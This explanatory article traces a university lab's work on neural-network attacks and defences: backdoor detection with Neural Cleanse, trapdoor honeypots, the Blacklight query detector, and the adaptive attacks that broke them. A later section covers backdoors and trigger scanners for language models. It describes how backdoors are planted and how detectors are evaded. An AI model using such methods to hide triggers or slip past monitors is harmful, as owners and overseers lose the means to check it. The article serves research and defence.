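# SAND Lab's machine learning security research before Glaze

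## The lab and the kinds of attack it studied

SAND Lab is a computer science research group at the University of Chicago, directed by Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng. It is best known for Glaze, a program it released in 2023, designed to keep AI image generators from copying artists' styles. An artist runs Glaze on a picture before posting it online. The program changes the picture very slightly so that a generator later trained on it learns the wrong style, as Shan, Cryan and colleagues explain in *Glaze* (2023).

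Before Glaze, the lab spent several years protecting neural networks from people who try to fool or sabotage them. It published a method for finding hidden behaviour in a trained network, a way of luring attackers into a planted weakness, and a monitor for suspicious queries. In the same years it built Fawkes, which alters photos of faces so that facial recognition systems learn the faces incorrectly. Glaze drew heavily on this work, and the security researchers who criticised Glaze applied standards that their field had developed through work on defences for neural networks.

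### Two networking researchers

Both directors worked in other fields before machine learning. Zhao finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2004, for which he built Tapestry, a system that lets many computers find data among themselves without a central index. He then worked on peer-to-peer networks, online social networks, radio spectrum, and the behaviour of internet users, according to the University of Chicago's *Ben Zhao* profile. Zheng worked on wireless communication and became known for cognitive radios, which look for unused frequencies and switch to them. After finishing her doctorate in 1999, she spent six years at Bell Labs and Microsoft Research Asia and then twelve at the University of California, Santa Barbara, according to her University of Chicago page. Zhao was also a professor at Santa Barbara. The two are married and moved to Chicago together in 2017. The S in SAND now stands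 for "Security", but it stood for "Systems" in University of Chicago Magazine's *Data mind*, a profile from around 2018.

The lab's researchers already made a practice of attacking other people's systems and then telling the owners. In 2016 they showed that fake "ghost riders" on the navigation app Waze could report false accidents, reroute traffic and track users. A year later they trained a neural network on thousands of Yelp reviews until it wrote restaurant reviews that readers could not tell from real ones, and they used what they learned to work on detectors.

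Zhao dates his move into machine learning security to 2016, but he and Zheng had co-written a related paper two years earlier. *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) studied software that uses machine learning to spot people paid to post fake content. It examined what happens when those people change their behaviour to escape detection, or corrupt the data from which the detector learns. The lab returned to both problems throughout its later work.

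### What a classifier does

A classifier is a neural network that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a classifier that reads traffic signs for a self-driving car takes a photo, represented as a long list of pixel values, and gives it a label such as "stop", "yield" or "speed limit". Developers train it on thousands of correctly labeled photos, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels.

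The network's earlier layers turn the photo, x, into a shorter list of numbers, often written Φ(x), and a final layer picks the label from that list. These numbers are the photo's features, and the space of all such lists is the feature space. Two photos of stop signs, one in sunshine and one in snow, differ in nearly every pixel, but a well-trained network places them close together in feature space. A stop sign and a speed limit sign on the same pole, against the same sky, share most of their pixels but should end up far apart. A tiny change in pixels can therefore cause a large change in features, and someone who can find such a change can control how the network classifies the photo.

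Features are also reusable. Li's (2023) doctoral dissertation from the lab, *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Networks in the Wild*, describes the usual shortcut for a small company that cannot afford to train a model from scratch. The company copies all but the last layer of a large "teacher" model, adds a new last layer for its own labels, and trains the resulting "student" on a modest amount of its own data. Image generators produce pictures instead of labels, but they also have a feature space, and Glaze operates in that space.

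### Three ways to make it wrong

Suppose an attacker wants the car to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. One way is to alter the photo, x, without changing the classifier. The attacker looks for a small change, δ, such that the network labels x as "stop" but x + δ as "speed limit". No pixel may change by more than a set limit, chosen so that a person won't notice the difference. The altered photo is called an adversarial example. Li's dissertation shows a photo of a dog that a network correctly labels as a border collie but, after a nearly invisible change, labels as an indigo bunting, a small blue bird.

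Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker slips bad examples into the training data, such as photos of stop signs labeled "speed limit", and the network learns the wrong label. Li points out that if this crude kind of poisoning lowers the model's accuracy, the owner will notice and never deploy the model. Subtler versions keep the labels correct and alter the pixels instead. Fawkes and Glaze let people poison their own photos and artists poison their own art in this subtler way.

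*Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues, defined a backdoor as a hidden pattern trained into a network that produces unexpected behaviour "if and only if" a trigger is present. The trigger is a particular pattern in the input. With the traffic signs, it might be a small yellow square. The attacker pastes the square onto a random share of the training photos, whatever sign they show, and relabels all of them "speed limit". After training, the network reads ordinary signs correctly but reads any sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. This method comes from an attack called BadNets, which worked more than 99% of the time on a standard set of handwritten digits without hurting the model's ordinary performance. An owner who tests such a model on normal photos sees nothing wrong, because none of them has a yellow square.

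The boundaries between these attacks are less clear than the definitions suggest. Li classes backdoors as a kind of poisoning because poisoned data is one way to insert them. But a third party can also download a finished model, add a backdoor without access to the original training data, and post the result as an "improved" version. Backdoors differ from adversarial examples in that they require someone to tamper with the model. Wang and colleagues instead distinguished them by saying that each adversarial example works on only one image. That was too strong, because universal patches can fool an untouched model on many different images, and the lab itself later tested one of its defences against them.

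The lab also designed its own attacks. Ordinary backdoors do not survive when a student model is built from a teacher model, because the student discards the label that the backdoor targets. The lab's "latent backdoor", which Li describes, avoids this by working in feature space. The attacker retrains the teacher to represent any image with the trigger the way it represents images of the target label, then deletes that label from the teacher's list. The backdoor becomes active only when a customer builds a student that includes the label. The attack worked on traffic signs, volunteers' irises and politicians' faces. Retraining every layer of the student disrupted it, but could reduce accuracy. Li also found that backdoors fade in models whose owners keep updating them with new, clean data, so the usual description of backdoors as "hidden indefinitely" is true only for models that are never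 updated.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model, including its architecture and weights, which makes adversarial examples fairly easy to compute. The attacker can calculate how much making each pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the "speed limit" score. Together, these values form the gradient. The attacker shifts every pixel a little in the helpful direction, recalculates, and repeats until the label changes.

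With black-box access, the attacker can only send in photos and read the answers, as a customer of an online service would. The attacker can train a substitute model and alter a photo to fool it, since the same photo may also fool the original. Alternatively, the attacker can query the original repeatedly, changing the photo a little each time and learning from the answers which changes helped. According to Li, a successful attack can take only a few hundred queries, which is few enough to worry anyone who sells access to a model.

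### Why a defence has to survive an adaptive attack

A defence can block the standard attack without making the network much harder to fool. Suppose the owner of the traffic-sign classifier adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the network. The standard white-box attack now fails, because the rounding removes most tiny changes and reduces the slopes the attacker was following to zero. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the slopes as if the step were absent, and the attack often works again. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. After many seemingly strong defences were broken, researchers came to insist on testing defences against adaptive attacks.

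Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, describes efforts to break defences from the attackers' perspective. Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye and David Wagner had examined the defences against adversarial examples that appeared at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The vast majority did nothing to make models more robust. They only made it hard for attacks to follow the models' gradients, and slightly modified attacks defeated them. Two years later, Carlini and three other colleagues broke all thirteen of the newer defences they picked, mostly through the same flaw. Researchers knew about the flaw by then, and those who proposed the newer defences had argued at length in their papers that their defences did not have it.

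Carlini's group chose defences that "looked interesting", so thirteen out of thirteen is not a failure rate for the whole field. It is more telling that ten of the thirteen papers already included an adaptive attack by their own authors, who had failed to break their defences and concluded that they were sound. Carlini puts part of this down to incentives, since someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. A paper's own report that its defence withstood adaptive attacks is weak evidence until outsiders have tried to break it. SAND Lab's papers regularly contain such reports. The Glaze paper, for example, gives a success rate above 85% against adaptive countermeasures.

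A defence can meet the standard without stopping every attacker. Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do, and Carlini complains that reviewers reject good papers for choosing a narrow one. The lab's defences have narrow threat models. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that most of a model's labels have no backdoor. The fair test uses an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works and stays within the stated limits. For Fawkes and Glaze the roles are reversed, and whoever trains a model on the altered images is the one who adapts to the defence.

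### Five papers

Five of the lab's papers matter most for the route to Glaze.

- Neural Cleanse came out in May 2019, when Wang and colleagues presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It protects the owner of a model against whoever hid a backdoor in it.
- *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), the paper on trapdoors, went online in April 2019 and appeared at a conference in November 2020. It protects model owners against people who compute adversarial examples, by planting weaknesses that attract them.
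- Fawkes went online in February 2020, and Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, published it that August. It protects people with photos on the internet against companies that would train facial recognition on them.
- Blacklight went online in June 2020, and Li, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Blacklight*, published it in August 2022. It protects model owners against black-box attackers who work by repeated queries.
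- Glaze followed in 2023, with a university announcement in February and publication at the USENIX Security conference later that year. It protects artists against anyone who trains an image generator to copy their style.

For at least two years before Glaze, SAND Lab was working for model owners and against model trainers at the same time. The University of Chicago computer science department says Zhao's practice of using "attacks" to build protective tools began in 2020 with Fawkes, which suggests something like a shift from guarding models to fighting them. The dates don't fit that account well. Trapdoors, which turn a deliberately planted weakness into a defence, were online ten months before Fawkes. The first version of *Blacklight*, a defence for model owners, appeared four months after Fawkes, and the final version followed in June 2022. *Blacklight* was published that August, a month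 before the artists who prompted Glaze contacted the lab.

Zheng, Zhao and Shawn Shan co-wrote all five papers. Shan earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at Chicago and stayed in the lab for a doctorate. He is the first author of Fawkes and Glaze. Emily Wenger, another doctoral student in the lab, worked on Fawkes, Blacklight and Glaze.

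## Backdoors: finding them with Neural Cleanse and planting them as trapdoors

Someone who downloads a traffic-sign classifier has no list of triggers to test. A trigger can have any shape or colour and sit anywhere in the photo. Neural Cleanse avoids the need for such a list by measuring, for each label, how much photos must be changed before the classifier assigns them that label.

A patch that turns every kind of sign into a speed limit has to cover a good part of the photo in a clean model, but a few yellow pixels are enough in a model infected with the yellow-square backdoor. Wang and colleagues described the backdoor as a "shortcut" into the infected label from every other label. Because the trigger works on every photo, the smallest patch that does the same can't be larger than the trigger. Attackers also want small triggers, which people are less likely to notice. An infected label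 should therefore stand out because an unusually small patch is enough to reach it.

### How Neural Cleanse rebuilds a trigger

The model owner needs the model and a set of correctly labeled clean photos. For one label, y, the program looks for a patch that would make the model assign y to all of them. The patch consists of a mask, m, and a pattern, Δ. The mask gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the original to cover, and the pattern gives the colour to cover it with. Adding the patch to a photo, x, produces

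x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0, the photo stays as it was, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. The program then adjusts m and Δ step by step to make this sum as small as possible across the clean photos:

loss(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered photo, and the loss is high when that output is far from y. The second term, |m|, is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The weight λ sets how heavily to penalize larger patches. Without the second term, the program could paste a whole speed limit sign over every photo. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the patch kept working on more than 99% of the photos.

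The program repeats the search for every label, which gives one mask size per label. It then checks for suspiciously small masks using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect.

In an invented example, a classifier has ten labels with mask sizes of 12, 60, 72, 75, 78, 80, 82, 85, 90 and 95. The median is 79. The distances from the median are 67, 19, 7, 4, 1, 1, 3, 6, 11 and 16, and the median of those distances is 6.5. Multiplying by 1.4826, a standard constant that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation, gives 9.64. The label with a mask size of 12 therefore has an anomaly index of 67 / 9.64, or about 6.95. Neural Cleanse flags it because its mask is small and its index is above 2. The label at 60 scores 1.97, just below the threshold. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the label at 12 would score only about 2.7,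 because its extreme value lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

### Six infected models

Wang and colleagues tested six infected models. They made four with BadNets, the poisoning attack described earlier, using a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger. These models recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces. The other two, both for face recognition, came from the researchers who invented a different method, the Trojan Attack. In that method, the attacker designs the trigger to strongly activate particular neurons and doesn't need the original training data.

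All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. Neural Cleanse found the infected label every time, but it also flagged 23 clean labels in the infected YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 labels, and one in a Trojan Attack model. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 clean labels would be flagged by chance. But the clean YouTube Face model had no flagged labels, so the cutoff of 2 is better understood as a rule of thumb than as a precise error rate. The lab argued that the false alarms did little harm, since those labels were easier to attack and patching them reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

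Once the owner has rebuilt the trigger, they can train the model to "unlearn" the backdoor. The lab took a tenth of the training data (all of it for PubFig, the smaller face dataset), added the rebuilt trigger to a fifth of those images, kept the correct labels, and trained the model for one more pass. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for this method and for retraining on clean images alone.

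| Model | Labels | Attack success before | After unlearning | After clean retraining | Accuracy before → after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 98.5% → 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 96.5% → 92.9% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% | 97.5% → 97.9% |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 95.7% → 97.4% |
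| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4% → 78.8% |

Unlearning cut attack success from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Retraining on clean images alone achieved most of this reduction for the Trojan models but almost none of it for the four BadNets models, which needed the rebuilt trigger.

The rebuilt triggers didn't always match the attackers' originals. In the BadNets models, they appeared in the right place and looked roughly right. In the Trojan models, they appeared elsewhere and were much smaller, with a mask size of 311 against 3,481 for the original square. The search finds the smallest patch that activates the backdoor, and many patches can activate a sloppily made one. The mismatch weakened the lab's second repair, which switched off the neurons that the rebuilt trigger activated most. After the lab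 switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer of Trojan Square, the rebuilt trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's original still worked 87.3% of the time.

Checking every label is also slow. The full search took 5.2 hours for YouTube Face and could take up to 17 days for the Trojan models. The lab shortened the YouTube Face search to 1.3 hours by stopping early and then finishing the search only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample for comparison.

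### Where the method fails

The lab tested Neural Cleanse for weaknesses and found that it can miss large triggers. A large trigger makes the infected label's mask large too, so the mask no longer stands out from those of the clean labels. On traffic signs, detection failed once the white square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on how much an image must change for the model to misclassify it as a clean label. On YouTube Face, the lab could still detect triggers covering 39% of the image.

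Infecting many labels also makes them harder to detect as outliers, because small masks are no longer unusual. The outlier test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels were infected. The search still rebuilt the right triggers, so a cautious owner could inspect them by eye or patch every label. When the lab infected all 43 labels and then patched them, average attack success fell to 2.83%.

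The search also relies on the trigger working on every kind of image. An attacker could make a trigger that causes a model to classify stop signs as speed limits but doesn't affect yield signs. The lab proposed searching every pair of starting and target labels, which multiplies the work by the number of labels. It tested this on only one pair of handwritten digits, which is weak evidence that the fix works.

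Later attackers exploited similar gaps. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) pointed out that Neural Cleanse in effect looks for small adversarial patches and treats them as evidence of a backdoor, so a backdoor trained with the detector in mind escaped it. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reported that changing the trigger's size, or accepting a less reliable backdoor, was enough to avoid detection. SAND Lab's *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) found that Neural Cleanse also had trouble with the lab's own latent backdoors. It couldn't check the teacher model, which no longer had the target label, and in the infected student it rebuilt a trigger quite unlike the real one.

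So a clean result from Neural Cleanse doesn't show that a model is safe from an attacker who knows about the method. Its general approach, reconstructing triggers, has done better than the original program. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) credits Neural Cleanse as the first method to do this, and others developed the idea in TrojAI, a competition-based research program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitions. A team led by Purdue University replaced Neural Cleanse's label-by-label search with one that keeps returning to the most promising labels, cutting scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another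 older method.

That team scored between 0.90 and 0.92 AUC in the first four image rounds. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random infected model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Reese and colleagues still list large or inconsistent triggers among the approach's weaknesses. They also found that clean models can pick up "natural" trojans by learning accidental shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. A small rebuilt trigger is therefore good evidence of a vulnerability but weaker evidence that somebody planted it.

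### From images to language models

Wang and colleagues tested only image models and left other kinds of data to future work. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why text is harder. The program searches by making small changes, such as turning a pixel slightly yellower, and checking whether they help, but a word can't be made slightly more like another word. The number of possible phrases is also enormous. And some words push a model towards an answer for good reasons, even without a backdoor. For example, adding "magnificent" to a bad film review may make a model call it positive.

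The same Penn State group made progress on the last problem a year later. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) poisoned a small language model so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" made it label bad reviews as positive. When they ranked single words by how strongly they pushed the answer towards "positive", "seriously" came 830th, behind words like "Effective" and "adept". They then penalised words that moved a review's features towards those of genuinely positive reviews. "Seriously" rose to second place, because it changed the answer without making the review's features resemble those of a positive one.

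The researchers tested the method on ten poisoned copies of Qwen3-4B, a larger model that sorted questions into seven topics. It recovered 25 or all 30 of the trigger's tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on how they had poisoned the data, while four earlier methods recovered at most 8. But a scan took about 23 hours even for a smaller model with only two labels. When the group built a trigger from two strongly positive words, the method missed it in all ten models, although that backdoor also responded to other positive words and a simple filter could remove the trigger.

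These models were still classifiers, with a fixed list of labels, so the program can test each label as the attacker's target. An attacker may want a chatbot to produce any sentence, so there is no such list to test. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) identifies this as one of the obstacles. BAIT, a scanner from the Purdue-led team, searches for the attacker's sentence instead of the trigger. A backdoored model that receives the first token of that sentence tends to complete it, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a first token and checks whether the model continues the same way across many unrelated prompts. Reese and colleagues report that BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 across 125 models, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-search methods adapted to the task.

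That is a strong result for backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, as those in the test models did. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved problem, because an attacker can use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as the trigger. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, published in 2026, has a similar gap. It tries to get a model to repeat poisoned training examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring strings in them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls it a significant advance, but aimed mainly at fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

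Even a successful search may not find the attacker's own words. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, much as the Trojan face models responded to patches nobody had planted. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) instead trains a poisoned model to generate candidates for its own trigger. Neural Cleanse's idea also works on language models that act as classifiers, but it requires a lot of computation. For models that generate free text, the best results so far come from looking for something other than the trigger.

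### Planting a shortcut on purpose

The owner of the traffic-sign classifier can also plant a backdoor, called a trapdoor, to detect attacks, and record the pattern of activations it produces inside the network. An attacker computing an adversarial example follows the gradient towards a small change that produces the wrong label, and the trapdoor is meant to be the easiest such change to find. The resulting example may still fool the classifier, but the owner can detect it because its activations match the recorded pattern.

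The owner plants a trapdoor the way an attacker plants a backdoor, except that the pattern is faint, blended into the image at about 10% strength. The owner then runs many images with the trapdoor through the network and averages their features to get a signature. When a new image arrives, the detector computes the cosine similarity between its features and the signature for the label the network gave it, which is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the detector treats the image as an attack. The owner chooses a false positive rate and uses the scores of harmless images to set the threshold that produces it.

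The lab tested the trapdoor defense on four image datasets against six standard attacks. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and the classifier lost at most 1.04% of its accuracy. A 5% rate means one false alarm in every 20 harmless images, which is a lot for a busy service. At a 2% rate, the detector still caught at least 88.3% of attacks.

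*Gotta Catch 'Em All* also proves mathematically that an image whose features closely resemble the trapdoor's will probably fool the model. The defence needs the converse, that every image that fools the model resembles the trapdoor, but the proof doesn't cover this. The lab acknowledged the gap and relied on experiments to show that attacks do produce images resembling the trapdoor.

An attacker might first try to find the trapdoors with Neural Cleanse. This failed when every label had a trapdoor, because no label was then an outlier. Removing the trapdoors didn't help much either. Even when the lab gave the attacker the original, trapdoor-free model, at most 3% of the adversarial examples computed on it worked on the protected model.

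### Carlini's test

After a conference accepted the trapdoor paper, Carlini offered to test the defence, and the lab gave him its code. The lab had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks. Carlini's attack, described in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), reduced the AUC to 0.02 for the baseline version, within the same limits on how much an image could change. At 0.02, the detector nearly always rates a harmless image as more suspicious than an attack.

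Carlini spent two and a half hours on the attack, which adapted well-known methods. It also worked when the attacker didn't know the trapdoor's signature, so the lab couldn't object that he had assumed too powerful an opponent. His first, less effective attempt had the same form as an adaptive attack the lab had tried without success, and he couldn't explain why the lab's version had failed. He had described the same problem in other defences.

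The lab added Carlini's results to its paper before publication and wrote that his attacks "effectively break the trapdoor defense" in its basic form. It also amended the design so that the detector compares only a random selection of neurons, which the owner can change at any time, and the model can have several trapdoors per label. In the lab's tests on handwritten digits, an attacker who knew the signature succeeded about 40% of the time when the detector checked 5% of the neurons, down from nearly 90%. The lab called these results preliminary, and Carlini did not test the amended version.

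## Query similarity: how Blacklight detects an attack in progress

Trapdoors, like most defences against adversarial examples, check one image at a time. By 2022 the lab itself listed them among approaches that had "nearly all" proven vulnerable to later attacks. *Blacklight* describes a detector that keeps a record of the images a classifier has already received and looks for the similar queries an attacker submits while still working on an adversarial example.

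### Why a black-box attack leaves a trail

A black-box attacker who wants a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit can't see the gradient and must estimate it from the classifier's answers. They add faint random noise to the photo, send it, and note whether the answer moved towards "speed limit". One answer reveals very little, so they repeat this many times with fresh noise and average the results to get a rough direction. Then they change the photo slightly in that direction and start again. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) reports that about 96% of the queries in HopSkipJump, a widely used attack, are used only to estimate directions.

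An attack like this typically takes thousands or tens of thousands of queries, nearly all of them slight variations on one photo. The noise has to be small for the gradient estimate to be accurate, and the finished image has to look like the original. Some attacks search at random instead of estimating a gradient, but they also have to converge on an image almost identical to the original. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, the lab found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of ordinary images.

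In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner had already proposed watching for such queries. Their detector kept a separate query history for each account and used a neural network to measure how similar the images were. If a new query was too close to its nearest neighbours in the history, the service could ban the account. They measured success by the number of accounts an attacker would need, assuming that each would require a resource such as a valid phone number or credit card.

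SAND Lab argued that banning accounts does not stop these attacks because fake accounts are cheap. In its example, an attack needed 328 queries, and the older detector caught the attacker about once every 50 queries. The attacker switched accounts each time, so the service rejected only 6 queries and answered the other 322. An attacker who knew the limit could send 30 queries from each account and never trigger a ban. Pooling all accounts' queries into one history would prevent this, but the detector slows down as its history grows. With a million stored images from CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny photos, it took 12 seconds to check each new image, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier itself.

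### From image to fingerprint

Blacklight pools all queries, whoever sent them, and reduces each image to a short fingerprint to speed up comparison. A CIFAR10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value between 0 and 255, for a total of 3,072 values.

The program first hides small changes. It adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each value, then divides by 50 and rounds down:

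Q(x) = ⌊((x + salt) mod 255) / 50⌋

The "mod 255" wraps large sums back round to zero. Each position in the image has its own salt, which stays the same between queries. With a salt of 37, a value of 120 gives a sum of 157, and 157 / 50 rounds down to 3. If the attacker raises the value to 126, the sum becomes 163, which also gives 3, so the change disappears. The change would show only if the sum crossed a boundary, such as 150 or 200, and the salt hides the boundaries from the attacker. Blacklight uses the rounded copy only for detection, and the classifier still receives the original image.

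The program then lays the rounded values out in a row and slides a window of 20 along it, one value at a time. The first window covers values 1 to 20, the second covers 2 to 21, and the last of the 3,053 windows covers 3,053 to 3,072. The program runs each window through a one-way hash function, which turns the 20 values into one long number. The same values always give the same hash, but changing any of them gives an unrelated one. It is impractical to recover the values from the hash.

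Blacklight sorts the 3,053 hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the image's fingerprint. Because hashes are effectively random numbers, the top 50 represent a random sample of the windows, which the attacker can't predict. But two nearly identical images have mostly the same hashes, so their fingerprints are mostly the same. Blacklight looks up the new fingerprint in a table of earlier ones and rejects the query if the fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any of them.

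By a rough calculation, if an attacker raises every value in an image by 1, a little over 2% of the values cross a rounding boundary. A window keeps its hash only if none of its 20 values cross, which happens about 62% of the time. The original and altered images would therefore share about 31 of the 50 hashes in their fingerprints, enough for Blacklight to reject the query.

Checking a CIFAR10 image takes 4 to 8 milliseconds with a million fingerprints stored. The service has to clear the fingerprints periodically, for example every day or two, to limit storage. The lab chose to reject queries instead of banning accounts partly because a false alarm then denies an honest customer only one answer.

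### Eight attacks on four datasets

The lab tested Blacklight against eight attacks on classifiers for handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, running each attack 1,000 times per dataset (500 for ImageNet) with up to 100,000 queries per run. Blacklight detected every run, usually within 2 to 9 queries. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no run succeeded, even though the attacker kept trying. The drop to 0% is impressive on CIFAR10, where at least 89% of runs succeeded without Blacklight. It means less for one attack on handwritten digits, which succeeded only 1% of the time without Blacklight.

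Blacklight detected more than 96% of the individual queries for seven of the attacks. For the eighth, the Boundary attack, it detected 95% on ImageNet but only about 64% on three other datasets. This attack starts from a different image that already has the wrong label and moves slowly towards the original. Blacklight needed 18 to 42 queries on average to detect it. The attacker still received answers to about a third of the queries on those three datasets, but no run succeeded, even when the lab allowed a million queries.

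At the threshold of 25 shared hashes, the false positive rate was below 0.1% on all four datasets. Real services receive more repetitive images, so the lab also collected 80,000 Flickr photos for each of 20 search terms. The rate for these photos ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". For frames from YouTube videos, it was 1.74%. The lab removed exact duplicates before measuring these rates. Blacklight would have flagged them, so someone who innocently uploads the same photo twice would have the second one rejected.

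The lab also tested Blacklight against adaptive attacks. Adding noise to the queries, or rotating and shifting them, either ruined the attack or failed to hide it. A stronger attack involved trying to work out Blacklight's settings, then spreading changes across the image to alter as many hashes as possible. It succeeded in up to 25% of runs when the lab switched off the salt used in rounding, but never with the salt on. Waiting for the table to clear after each rejection worked, but with daily clearing the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

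Blacklight can't stop an attacker who trains a substitute model and computes the adversarial example on that model. The lab also warned that the method was "not future-proof", because an attack that avoided highly similar queries would evade it.

### Attackers learn from rejections

The following year, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) adapted six existing attacks to four defences that remember past queries, including Blacklight. On multiple datasets, adaptation raised the best attack's success rate against each defence from close to 0% to almost 100%. The general reason is that every rejection reveals something about the defence's similarity threshold, which the attacker can use to adjust later queries.

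Feng and colleagues used the lab's limits on the number of queries and on how much the image could change. They also confirmed that the unmodified attacks failed against Blacklight. The table shows CIFAR10 results for the five attacks that both groups tested. The last column comes from Feng and colleagues, and the others come from the lab.

| Attack | Success without a defence | Queries Blacklight caught | Success against Blacklight | Success after adaptation |
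|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 98.3% | 0% | 99% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 97.1% | 0% | 82% |
| QEBA | 99% | 96.9% | 0% | 98% |
| SurFree | 100% | 96.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Boundary | 95% | 64.4% | 0% | 98% |

Feng and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success for SurFree and Boundary, while the lab had required a particular one. That made those two attacks easier, but it doesn't explain the results for the other three, which still had to reach a chosen label. Not every adaptation worked as well on the larger images in ImageNet, where the adapted Boundary attack succeeded only 38% of the time, although NES reached 100%.

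Blacklight made attacks only slightly more expensive. NES needed about 1,500 queries on CIFAR10 instead of about 900, which would add less than a dollar at the prices online services charged. The largest increase Feng and colleagues found was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

The lab's strongest adaptive attack on Blacklight had also used rejections to learn about the detector, but it had failed. The lab's attack on trapdoors had likewise failed before Carlini's succeeded.

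### The cost of a stricter detector

Feng and colleagues tested whether Blacklight could stop their adapted attacks if it were stricter and also flagged queries that were less alike. This change raised its false positive rate on about a million small photos from 0.2% to 0.9%, and each attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Several of the same researchers then studied this trade-off mathematically. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, began with a simple detector that rounds each image to the nearest point on a grid. It flags a query only if it lands on the same point as an earlier one. In that model,

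detection rate ≤ 1 − e · (1 − false positive rate)

where e is the probability that the attacker's noise pushes an image from the centre of its grid cell into another cell. If e is 0.3 and the false positive rate is 1%, the detector can catch at most 70.3% of the noisy queries. With no false positives, the limit falls to 70%. So reducing false alarms does lower the ceiling on detection, but at rates a real service might accept, the attacker's noise matters far more.

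Their experiments are stronger evidence of a trade-off than the formula. They varied the threshold for Blacklight and for PIHA, a similar defence, and measured false positives on up to a million images. Catching more attack queries always meant flagging more harmless ones, and stronger noise made the trade-off worse. But stronger noise also gave the attacker a poorer estimate of which direction to move in. A detector can therefore make an attack less efficient even when it misses many of the queries, which is consistent with Feng and colleagues' attacks needing extra queries.

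### Looking for more than similarity

Later defences also keep a record of past queries, but they look for other signs of an attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. An attack tends to form a cluster around one image, then another around an image close to it, and so on, while ordinary queries show no such pattern. In the paper's tests, the adaptive attack from Feng and colleagues succeeded 4.08% of the time against this defence and 77.63% of the time against Blacklight.

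Park and colleagues instead measure how the changes between queries relate to each other. Suppose an attacker sends the same photo three times with different random noise. The change from the first query to the second adds the second query's noise, and the next change removes it, so the two changes point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.5. For ordinary images, the cosine similarities vary much more. A small neural network trained on these patterns detected more than 99% of the query sequences from six standard attacks on both CIFAR10 and ImageNet.

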